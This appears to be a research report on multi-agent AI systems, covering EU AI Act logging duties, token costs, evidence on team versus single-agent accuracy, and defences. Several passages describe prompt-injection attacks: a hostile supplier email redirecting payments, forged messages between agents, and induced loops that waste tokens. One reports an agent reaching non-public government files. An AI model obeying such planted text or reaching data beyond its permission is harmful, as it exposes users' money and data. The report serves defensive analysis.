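Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the systems operated. This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

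Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems it does not list the events to record, and it does not mention messages between agents. Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability and human oversight, but no particular design. If a provider cannot trace a decision without the messages between its agents, it probably has to log them, but this is an inference from the purpose of the law.

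The Act also generally requires companies to keep these logs for at least six months. Claude Code keeps sub-agent transcripts for only 30 days by default, so a company using it in a high-risk system would have to change the setting or store copies elsewhere.

These rules probably would not cover the invoice assistant, since paying suppliers is not a listed use, but they could cover a similar team of agents that screened job applicants. The Act exempts some systems even in listed fields if they perform only narrow procedural tasks and do not profile people.

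Alzahrani and Alaskar point out that record-keeping laws assume logs are accurate. Connexin's original relay recorded events automatically, as Article 12 requires, but it listed the wrong agent as the sender of every forged message.

### The cost of recording more

Storing text costs little. Judging by the token counts Luo and colleagues report, a trace of about 156 steps contains around 50,000 tokens, or roughly 200 kilobytes. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would produce about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Saving the entire context window at every model call would take far more space, because each call repeats much of the previous one's text, but software can avoid this by storing only the changes.

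Privacy is a more serious problem. A full log of the invoice assistant would put private emails, suppliers' bank details and perhaps login credentials in one place, making it a target for attackers. It would also record the kind of careless sharing between agents that El Yagoubi and colleagues found in most team runs. European data protection law also requires companies to limit the personal data they collect and keep.

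The benefit is a faster response as well as a better investigation. Goli contrasts two incidents involving AI agents. At the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into non-public government files on 18 June, but the agency responsible did not hear about it until 10 September and so could not respond before then. Other things may have contributed to that delay.

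Surapani and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to keep full records of risky actions and summaries of the rest. This could have failed for the March payment, where the transfer was the risky action but the evidence of fraud came from a routine step in which an agent read an email. A summary of that step might have left out the fact that the account number came from outside.

It may be safer to treat the fields of the record differently. Identifiers, callers, recipients and links between steps take up little space and usually reveal less than the messages, so the company could keep them for every step. It could encrypt the emails and messages, limit who can read them and delete them sooner. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) also suggests storing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text. If the company deletes an email but keeps its hash, it can later check whether someone else's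 copy is identical to the original. The paper does not show which of these measures preserve enough detail for an audit. The company should at least keep the contents until suppliers have had time to notice a missing payment and complain.

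## Where do the extra tokens go?

Storing a 50,000-token trace costs almost nothing, but the agents that produced it may have used many times that number of tokens because they repeatedly read much of the same text. Each agent loads its own instructions, rereads its whole history at every call, and reads messages that other agents have already written or read. Checking and redoing work uses still more tokens.

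### The whole conversation at every call

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's software sends it the entire conversation each time. In an example from Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, Claude Code repairs a failing test in five requests: it reads the test, reads the code file it tests, makes an edit, runs the test and reports success. Each request contains everything that came before it.

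If an agent starts with *L* tokens of instructions and each call adds *g* tokens to its context window, then *n* calls read a total of

*nL* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. With 3,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 new tokens per call, an agent that makes 20 calls reads 250,000 tokens, although its context window never holds more than about 23,000.

A long document adds the most input tokens when an agent opens it early. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a method for forecasting token use, gives the increase as *n* × *g*, where *g* is the number of tokens that a stretch of work adds to the context and *n* is the number of calls that follow. A 10,000-token contract that the agent opens 15 calls before the end adds 150,000 tokens of input.

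Splitting the work among agents can reduce this rereading. If four agents make five calls each, with the same instructions and additions as before, they read 100,000 tokens between them instead of 250,000. But this assumes that no agent needs what another has read. If each agent passed everything it had read to the next, the total would again be 250,000.

Agents usually need some of each other's material and use tokens to get it. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent sometimes has to reread files the main session has already opened. OpenAI tells Codex users that sub-agents use more tokens than a comparable single agent because each does its own model and tool work.

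Instructions also add to the total. According to Anthropic, a teammate in Claude Code loads the same project instructions, tool connections and skills as an ordinary session, plus the lead's message. Copying the conversation as well can use many more tokens. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user compared two machines with the same set-up. One ran about 360 sub-agents that each began with a copy of a long conversation, and it used 2.6 times as many tokens as the other, which ran about 350 from a new session. This is one user's report, but it is consistent with the formula, where copying the conversation means a larger *L* for every sub-agent.

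### Tokens, price and time

Two runs with the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts, because vendors charge different prices for different kinds of token. Models write output one token at a time, which occupies the hardware for longer than reading does. Vendors can also save their work on text that the model has already read and reuse it in the next call, which is called prompt caching. These are Anthropic's approximate prices, relative to ordinary input:

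| Kind of token | Relative price |
| :- | :- |
| Ordinary input | 1 |
| Input that Anthropic saves for reuse (cache write) | up to 2 |
| Input that Anthropic reuses (cache read) | 0.1 |
| Output, including the model's reasoning | 5 |

Caching removes most of the saving from splitting the work in the example above. If a cache write costs twice the ordinary price, the single agent's 250,000 input tokens cost as much as 66,800 ordinary ones. The four agents' 100,000 cost as much as 63,200, because each agent has to cache its own instructions. Splitting the work therefore uses 60% fewer tokens but costs only about 5% less, before counting the cost of any handovers.

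The cache works only if a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one and goes to the same model. Agents with different roles therefore can't share much of it. A Claude Code teammate's cache also expires after five minutes by default, so a teammate that waits six minutes for another agent's answer has to process its whole context again at the higher price. Users can extend this to an hour, but Anthropic then charges more for each cache write.

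Elapsed time does not always rise with token use. Four agents working at once may finish sooner than one agent while using more tokens, and an agent waiting for a reply uses time but no tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends reporting tokens, money and time separately, and stating whether the time is the total for all calls or the time a user would wait.

### What a discussion costs

In a discussion, every message becomes input for several other agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for *K* agents that discuss a question over *T* rounds. Each agent makes one call per round, reading a prompt of *c* tokens and writing an answer of *m* tokens. From the second round on, it also reads the latest message from each of the other *K* − 1 agents. The total is

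*KT*(*c* + *m*) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*m*.

Suppose four agents discuss a question for three rounds, with a 1,000-token prompt and 500-token answers. Reading the prompt and writing answers uses 18,000 tokens, and reading the other agents' answers from the previous round uses another 12,000, for a total of 30,000. A single agent answering once uses 1,500 tokens, including the prompt, so the same total would be enough for 20 separate answers.

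If each agent instead reads every message from all earlier rounds, including its own, the total rises to 42,000 tokens, or 28 single answers. The difference grows quickly in longer discussions:

| Discussion | Agents read only the latest messages from others | Agents read all earlier messages |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 4 agents, 3 rounds | 30,000 | 42,000 |
| 8 agents, 3 rounds | 92,000 | 132,000 |
| 4 agents, 6 rounds | 66,000 | 156,000 |

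Doubling the number of agents roughly triples the tokens in both columns. Doubling the number of rounds has a similar effect only if the agents read the whole history.

The four-agent discussion and the 20 separate answers each use 30,000 tokens. The discussion uses 24,000 input and 6,000 output tokens, while the separate answers use 20,000 input and 10,000 output tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and nothing is cached, the separate answers cost about 30% more. But they can take less time because they can all run at once, while the discussion needs three successive rounds.

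The formula describes a mesh. A star avoids much of this cost because only the orchestrator reads all the reports. The formula also assumes that an agent writes each message once. In Claude Code's agent teams, an agent can warn everyone only by sending each teammate a separate message, so the user may also pay the output price several times for the same warning.

### What researchers have measured

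*AgentTaxo* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls the cost of duplicated text a "communication tax". It sorted agents into planners, reasoners and verifiers, and found that systems often resend the same reasoning to another agent for checking. According to the survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AgentTaxo found two to three input tokens for every output token. AgentTaxo tested MetaGPT, which works as a chain; CAMEL, where agents work as equals; and AgentVerse, which has a hierarchy.

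Most of the tokens go to loading context, which He and colleagues conclude is the main cost, but output probably makes up most of the bill. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and there are two or three input tokens for each output token, output accounts for 63% to 71% of the bill. Caching would raise that share.

In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens ChatDev used at each stage of software development. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. The researchers ran it on 30 small projects, including a chess game, with GPT-5 behind every agent. Code review used 59.4% of the tokens on average, while writing the first version of the code used 8.6% and design used 2.4%. Programmer and reviewer agents passed the full code back and forth, so even a small correction could require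 them to read all of it again.

Input made up 53.9% of ChatDev's tokens, visible output 24.4% and reasoning 21.6%. Input's share was 6.9% in the first coding stage and 80.2% in documentation, where agents read a lot of code to write a short manual. These results come from one system and one model, and another design might send reviewers only the lines that had changed. But they suggest that the company should budget separately for checking invoices, as this may cost more than extracting their details.

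### Why the bill is hard to predict

The same agent can cost very different amounts to run on the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran single coding agents on 500 software problems, using eight models and four runs per problem. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task.

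In these long runs, rereading accounted for the largest share of both cost and tokens. He and colleagues put the ratio of input to output tokens in this study at more than 150 to 1. At Anthropic's prices, one output token costs as much as 50 tokens read from the cache, so 150 cached tokens cost three times as much as one output token. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest expense at every stage of the work.

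The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Models also used more tokens on problems none of them could solve than on problems all of them could. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop.

Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take were a weak guide to token use. About 7% of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. The models' own predictions were not much better. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and then estimate its token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model tended to underestimate. Two of the models used more than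 twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task.

Bai and colleagues did not test teams, whose bills could be more or less predictable than a single agent's. Suppose the cost of each of four agents typically varies by 50% around its average. If the costs are independent, high and low ones partly cancel out, and the total varies by only 25%. But a long report from the email reader also makes the orchestrator's calls more expensive, and a mistake can make several agents repeat their work. If all four costs rise and fall together, the total varies by the full 50%. In either case, if each agent's estimate is a third too low, the team's total estimate will also be a third too low.

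A forecast can improve once the work is under way. Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast on records of earlier runs, so it makes no extra model calls. It predicts how many calls remain and how much the context will grow, then updates the forecast after each call. They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks with six models, and compared TokenCast's error with that of the best rival method in each of 96 comparisons:

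| When TokenCast makes the forecast | Average change in error |
| :- | :- |
| Before the task starts | 2.2% higher |
| Before a model call | 1.9% lower |
| During a model call | 30.4% lower |
| After a model call, for the rest of the task | 27.8% lower |

The average across all 96 comparisons was 14.5% lower, but all the substantial improvement came after the agent had started work. TokenCast is therefore more useful to an operator for deciding whether to continue a run than for deciding whether to start one.

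Ouyang and colleagues tested that use by replaying 288 recorded coding runs with GPT-5.4. Stopping runs according to the forecast used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs finish. The replay did not check whether those runs solved the problem, so some may not have.

TokenCast also needs training examples of the type of task it will predict. On unfamiliar types of task, its error was 31% to 47% higher than that of the models' own predictions, but after training on 20 tasks of the new type, it was 15% to 18% lower. A company could collect that many invoice runs in a day. Ouyang and colleagues designed the method for an agent that makes one call after another, so for a team it would also have to predict whether the orchestrator will start more agents.

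### What developers tell their customers

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Single agents used about four times as many as a chat, so the multi-agent system used a little under four times as many as a single agent. People who quote 15 as the increase from one agent to several are using the wrong baseline.

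A chat is also an unstable baseline. Bai and colleagues found that their coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, while Anthropic reported that its own agents used four times as many as its chats. These multiples describe particular products and tasks, so they are not reliable estimates for an invoice assistant.

Anthropic now tells Claude Code users that agent teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when teammates run in plan mode, in which they draw up a plan before changing anything. It does not say how large these teams are, and the multiple should vary with team size because larger teams use more tokens. If the teams have a lead and the recommended three to five teammates, for a total of four to six agents, each agent uses somewhat more tokens than a standard session.

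OpenAI doesn't publish how many times more tokens Codex uses when it runs multiple agents. A single number would probably be of little use, since teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments took 58% to 515% more turns than a single agent, depending on how they were organised.

### How a fault becomes a bill

Agents may keep repeating a failed step until something stops them. Suppose the contracts agent rejects an invoice because the contract is missing from its folder. The orchestrator asks the records agent to search again, the records agent finds nothing new, and the contracts agent rejects the invoice again. Each round adds messages to the agents' context windows, so later rounds can cost more than earlier ones.

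An attacker can cause the same kind of loop deliberately. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes using this against online scammers, by making their AI agents waste the scammers' money. One test targeted a team with a supervisor, two workers and an auditor. The auditor kept rejecting the work, so one request led to 50 rounds, 200 model calls and 866,520 tokens.

Single agents are vulnerable to this too. In another test, one agent used 1,333,546 tokens over 50 rounds as it repeatedly reread and criticised its own work. The tasks were different, so the totals do not show which design is more vulnerable. The single agent had used only 6,976 tokens after the first five rounds, so an alarm that checked only the start of the run would have missed the problem. The delegation loop that Malla and Siby tested crashes the system instead of keeping it running.

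Delegation can also multiply agents. If an orchestrator starts five sub-agents, each of those starts five more, and each of those does the same, the system has 155 sub-agents. At 10,000 tokens of instructions each, they use 1.55 million tokens before doing any work. A limit on how many agents run at once only spreads this token use over a longer period. A depth limit of one stops sub-agents from starting their own, so only the first five would exist. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Vaughan, 2026) gives this limit as the default in the command-line version of Codex, along with a maximum of six agent threads at once.

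### What a spending cap can do

A cap on the tokens in each model call does not limit the total, because the orchestrator can always make another call or start another agent. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a cap on a whole session. All the agents draw on one token budget, and the software reminds them as the budget runs down and aborts their turns when it runs out.

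The sample settings in Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) set a limit of one million tokens but count each input token as a tenth of a token. A session that mostly rereads old text could therefore process nearly ten million tokens before reaching the limit. Sessions can also exceed the limit, because several agents may be mid-response when the budget runs out. Vaughan recommends leaving room for one full response from each agent that can run at once. For six agents with responses of up to 20,000 tokens, that is 120,000 tokens on top of the expected total.

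Companies can also cap spending for a whole account. Anthropic lets customers who pay by the token set a spending limit for a workspace, which can cover all their use of Claude Code. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises using the software that controls the agents to limit repetition, rather than relying on the agents to stop themselves. This matters most during an attack, because the attacker may have misled the agent that should decide to stop.

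A spending cap limits the bill, but an attacker may only want to stop the work. If all invoices share one monthly budget, a single hostile email could use it up and leave every other supplier unpaid. A separate cap for each invoice would confine the damage to one invoice, and the monthly cap could stay in place as a backup.

Stopping a run can also leave a job half done. If the budget runs out after the payments agent has sent the money but before the records agent has marked the invoice as paid, the next run may pay it again. The company's software should therefore check with the bank before it restarts an interrupted payment.

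## When does the extra spending buy better results?

A team of agents can beat a single agent simply because it makes more model calls. Four agents that discuss a question for three rounds make 12 calls. Comparing them with one agent that answers once doesn't separate the benefit of the discussion from the benefit of the 11 extra calls, which the company could have bought without building a team.

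The simplest way to spend more on one model is self-consistency, which means asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This often helps because correct answers tend to match, while mistakes vary. An equal-budget comparison gives the single agent the same budget as the team, measured in a stated resource such as tokens or money.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how much the choice of baseline matters, using results that Choi and colleagues obtained on 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

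| Method | Average accuracy |
| :- | :- |
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |
| Majority vote among the same five agents before they debate | 74.7% |

Debate appears to improve on a single answer by 4.5 percentage points, but the agents would have done even better by voting on their five initial answers without debating. Voting also cost less, because the debate required the same five answers plus the discussion that followed.

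If a cheaper baseline does at least as well as the team, that can therefore be enough to rule out a benefit from communication. To show that communication helps, researchers need a baseline that costs at least as much as the team. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. For reports or code, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the team with a single model call that reads several independent drafts and combines them.

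### Nine studies against a stronger baseline

In an audit published in November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to nine earlier studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single quick answer and repeated answers. In these five, teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those comparisons the advantage disappeared when the baseline was repeated answers. Only 15 of those 53 advantages over the single answer had been clearly larger than chance would explain.

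Across eight of the studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget, and they scored no higher than the baseline in 74% of comparisons. On average, they trailed repeated-answer baselines by 5.1 points and matched-budget baselines by 1.2 points, but only two studies supplied the matched-budget results.

These averages do not estimate how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies set out to test claims about teams sceptically and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Without that study, the average gap shrinks from 4.2 to 2.9 points.

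The ninth study, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), found that teams did better. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, trying many settings for each method and using up to about 20 times the compute needed for one answer. The best accuracy was 68.7% for self-consistency, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer, further copies rewrite those answers, and a last one combines them. Self-consistency stopped improving at about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested.

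In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, also on MMLU-Pro questions, a three-round debate among five copies of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did no better than voting. Debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with 13,982. Given the margin of error, debate could be at most 3.5 points better than voting. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below voting with the same number of tokens.

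The content of the messages seems to have mattered little in this debate. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each message with one about a different question, accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%. Taking a vote after the first round would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The larger model may be better at using other agents' answers, which would explain why mixture-of-agents helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. But Wunderlich and colleagues compared the best settings at roughly similar estimated computing times, which is a looser match than equal numbers of tokens. Debate's 1.3-point lead in their experiment is also small for a test of 1,000 questions.

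### Can a message add information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from messages between agents. An agent can only write a message from what it has already read or worked out. Any agent with the same material could write that message itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done. The best possible use of the original material is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of the message.

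Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is the full context and *M* is a message written from that context, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In the invoice assistant, an orchestrator that receives only the amount and account number cannot work out the sender's address from them, however long it thinks.

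The argument assumes that the single agent can see everything the team sees, that no agent gets new information from outside, such as a database search, and that the single agent makes perfect use of a context of any length. It also compares the best possible readers, and real models fall well short of them. A real model can improve its answer by doing more work on the same material, for example through discussion. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the theorem therefore cannot predict whether debate or voting will do better for the same number of tokens.

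Tran and Kiela tested the idea on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. They limited thinking tokens, meaning the text a model writes while reasoning, and gave a single agent the same total allowance as each of five kinds of team. The sequential team has a planner that divides the question into steps, a worker for each step, and a final agent that writes the answer. These are the average scores for four models on two sets of questions:

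| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams outperformed the single agent only when the allowance was 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. With larger allowances, the single agent did better than the sequential team, but debate nearly matched it. The comparison favored the teams because it did not count the tokens that agents used to read prompts and each other's messages, and because the single agent used less of its thinking allowance than the teams did.

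In a test of 1,175 questions using Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,000 thinking tokens, the sequential team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, while the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes helped it find the answer but sometimes led it away from the question. These tests used only text and no tools, so they provide little evidence about agents that search databases or run code.

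### Contexts that grow too long

Real models often do worse as their context fills up, which violates the assumption that they use it perfectly. Tran and Kiela imitated this by damaging the context of one model, Qwen3-30B. The single agent did better than the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, which is probably closer to a long email thread, the single agent stayed ahead.

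Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe a trade-off between a single agent, which becomes less reliable as its context grows, and a team, which loses some information each time one agent summarises its work for the next. In their running example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. They assume that its error rate is about 1% at first, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th, and that each handover ruins the result about 2% of the time.

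With those figures, one agent completes 20 transactions without a mistake 57% of the time, while a series of agents that each take five transactions does so 71% of the time. For 50 transactions, the rates are 6% and 41%. For six transactions, the single agent does slightly better because there is too little context to justify a handover.

Anchan and Sen measured both effects on a real ledger task with one model. They predicted that splitting the work would start to improve results at about ten steps, and it did so at 20, 50 and 100 steps. They didn't test fewer than 20 steps, so the ten-step threshold is unconfirmed.

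This result is better evidence for using fresh contexts than for using multiple agents. A single agent can get a similar benefit by summarising its finished work and dropping the details from its context, and some products already do this automatically. An equal-budget comparison on a long task should let the single agent summarise its work in this way.

### Evidence that one agent cannot have

Extra spending on a team is easier to justify when no single agent can see all the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle about choosing a candidate, in which the evidence given to every agent pointed to the wrong one. Six further clues pointed to the right one, but each of the five agents saw only two of them. When the agents debated, they found the right candidate 18.2% of the time. A vote among 30 separate answers from agents with the same partial views used nearly as many tokens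 but succeeded only 1% of the time, because voting doesn't let agents share their clues.

But the debate still did worse than guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time, because the agents all shared their full set of clues in only 6% of puzzles. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. This experiment suggests that a company should give one agent all the evidence if it is free to do so. The model was small, though, and agents using a stronger one might share their clues better.

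Sometimes a company can't or won't give a single agent full access. It may not want one agent to have both the mailbox and the bank login, or the evidence the agent needs may belong to a supplier that will answer questions but won't hand over its files. The useful comparison is then between different ways of dividing the work among agents.

Parallel search is another good reason to use a team. The theorem does not apply when agents gather new information from different sources, and Kim and colleagues found their largest gains in this setting, on financial analysis. Working in parallel also saves time, but repeated answers can be generated in parallel too, so a team has a speed advantage only if the task divides into different parts.

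Agents that run on different models may also make different mistakes, which should help them correct each other. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's one test of this, mixing Llama and Qwen models made the agents' errors less alike but raised the accuracy of their vote by only 0.3 points.

### A team that defends networks

Some of the largest reported gains come from teams with specialised roles. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) used one in *COHORT* to defend a simulated company network. One agent suggests a defence against a known attack, a second turns it into commands for the network's devices, and a third criticises the commands, which the second can revise up to five times. The researchers then repeated the attack and counted the defence as successful if the attack completed fewer steps and the network could still reach an internal machine and the internet.

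They compared the full team with a version that never revised its work and with a single agent that did everything in one pass. All three used GPT-5.4 mini and had the same access to the devices. The last column divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate:

| Set-up | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt | Cost per success |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 10.7% | $0.09 | 60 s | $0.84 |
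| Team without revision | 38.6% | $0.22 | 96 s | $0.57 |
| Full team | 46.7% | $0.47 | 124 s | $1.01 |

The single agent did not have an equal budget. The full team succeeded more than four times as often but cost about five times as much per attempt, so each successful defence cost slightly more. The team without revision was the best value of the three.

Repeated attempts are a realistic alternative here because replaying each attack shows whether it worked. The single agent's ten attempts per run cost about $0.90 in total, and at least one succeeded in 78% of runs. Two attempts by the full team would cost about the same and, if independent, would succeed at least once 72% of the time. Four attempts by the team without revision would do so 86% of the time.

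The team has a clearer advantage for a company that wants several defences working together. When Frydman and colleagues combined the successful defences from each run, the share of attack steps that succeeded fell by about 52 percentage points with the full team's defences, 47 with those from the team without revision and 28 with the single agent's. The single agent might have closed some of this gap with more attempts or a chance to revise its commands, but the researchers did not test either.

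### A panel of medical specialists

Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, tested a team that picks the correct diagnoses for hospital patients from a list. An agent acting as the attending physician chooses three specialists to suit each case. Each specialist votes to keep or reject every diagnosis, or abstains, and the attending physician settles disagreements by weighing their reasons. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on 2,000 cases. The F1 score penalises both missed and wrong diagnoses, and 100 is perfect:

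| Method | F1 score | Every diagnosis right | Tokens per case |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One answer | 78.7 | 44.3% | 1,908 |
| Self-consistency, ten answers | 78.9 | 45.1% | 19,079 |
| Vote among agents working separately | 85.8 | 66.6% | 6,252 |
| Specialist panel | 87.5 | 67.1% | 15,458 |

With self-consistency, the single model used more tokens than the panel. But the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, so voting adds almost nothing. This probably explains why using ten answers scored only 0.2 points higher than using one.

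The agents working separately are a better baseline. They never saw each other's answers, but their instructions told them to judge every diagnosis in turn instead of just listing the correct ones. They achieved most of the panel's improvement with 40% of its tokens, so on this model the better instructions may have mattered more than the specialists or the physician's rulings.

The panel's advantage depended on the model. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the panel scored 82.2, while the separate agents scored 74.0, which was worse than a single answer. With Gemma 3 27B, the panel scored slightly lower than a method in which one agent challenges another's diagnoses. With GPT-5.4, the panel raised the score only from 90.0 to 91.3, and Lu and colleagues did not test any other use of the same budget on that model.

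### Large projects with published costs

Public evidence from large deployments is thin. According to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, published the costs of one such project in July 2026. Its agents had to build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch, and an existing set of tests measured the result. Planning agents on the strongest models divided up the work, and agents on cheaper models carried it out. Cursor ran the same task with several combinations of models, which helps developers choose models for a team. Finding out whether the team was worth its cost would require a comparison with a single agent on the same budget.

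Comparisons between multi-agent systems and single agents also need to account for access to tools. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that a workflow designed by experts raised GPT-5's score on one task with a very long context from 57.0% to 96.5%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that the workflow had tools the single agent lacked, so the gain cannot be credited to using multiple agents alone. Jwalapuram and colleagues also found that self-consistency beat six automated multi-agent frameworks on almost every test, often for less than a tenth of the cost.

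### Which design to try first

The evidence points to different designs for different kinds of work:

| Situation | Design to try first |
| :- | :- |
| Everything fits comfortably in one context | One agent |
| The same, but a wrong answer is expensive | One agent, with a vote among repeated answers |
| Software can test whether an attempt worked | Whichever design costs least per success |
| A long series of steps | Fresh contexts with short summaries, using one agent or several |
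| Separate searches of many sources | An orchestrator with parallel sub-agents |
| One agent must not have all the access | A team, even if it is no more accurate |

Extra spending also improves results more on hard cases. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted questions by how often the model answered them correctly in a single attempt. Spending 15 to 20 times as much raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. A company could therefore give routine invoices one pass and save the larger budget for unusual ones, if it can reliably tell them apart.

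A company that tries many designs should test the winner again on new cases. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, none of 20 team designs had a real advantage, but picking the best-scoring one still produced an apparent improvement 24.6% of the time.

An ordinary invoice, its purchase order and its contract fit easily into one context, and checking them takes only a few steps, so the company has little reason to use four agents instead of one for accuracy alone. Security is the better reason to pay for the extra tokens.

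## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable protection against hostile text is ordinary software that limits what each agent can do, because the limits hold even if the text misleads the model. But these limits can block legitimate work, and they can't undo an attack that gets through.

### Five questions for any defence

Yang and colleagues propose judging a defence by five questions:

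- Which route from the attacker to the damage does it block?
- What information does it use?
- When can it act, and what can it change?
- What has to be trustworthy for it to work?
- What can it repair if the attack succeeds?

This table applies the first four to protections that the invoice assistant might use:

| Protection | What it blocks | What it uses | When it acts | What it relies on |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
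| Instructions to be careful | Requests the model recognises as suspicious | Everything the agent reads | As the model chooses its next step | The model's judgement |
| Signed messages | Messages from impostors | The sender's signature | Before an agent reads the message | Secret keys, and senders that nobody has misled |
| Cleaning of messages | Text that looks like an instruction or has the wrong format | One message at a time | Before an agent reads the message | An accurate filter |
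| Tools limited by role | Actions outside an agent's job | Which agent is calling which tool | Before the tool runs | The software that enforces the limits, and the person who set them |
| Anomaly detection | Unusual patterns of messages | Traffic among all the agents | During or after the run | Complete records and a good model of normal traffic |
| Isolation | Outside text on its way to powerful agents | The design of the system | Before the run | The absence of any overlooked route |

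None of these protections repairs damage, so a company needs a separate recovery plan. Yang and colleagues also warn that blocking one step of an attack doesn't close every route to the same damage. Cleaning the email reader's reports won't protect the payments agent if that agent also reads a shared file containing the attacker's account number.

### Four defences on a six-agent team

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tested 14 attack routes, with 50 hostile texts on each, against a team of agents that analyses companies' financial filings. The team had an orchestrator and five specialists, including one that retrieved documents and one that ran code. The agents were already instructed to reject unauthorised requests, but 31.2% of the attacks succeeded.

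The researchers then added four defences:

- **Signed messages with provenance.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a list of the agents that contributed to it. Agents set unsigned messages aside.
- **Cleaning at agent boundaries.** Software checks the format and length of each message, and a small classifier looks for text that reads like an instruction.
- **Tools limited by role.** The document agent can search filings but cannot run code, for example. Software outside the model enforces this.
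- **Anomaly detection.** A monitor compares the agents' messages with a map of who normally contacts whom and flags departures from it.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each defence alone and with all four:

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool results (4 routes) | Messages between agents (4 routes) | Orchestrator's coordination (3 routes) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
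| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

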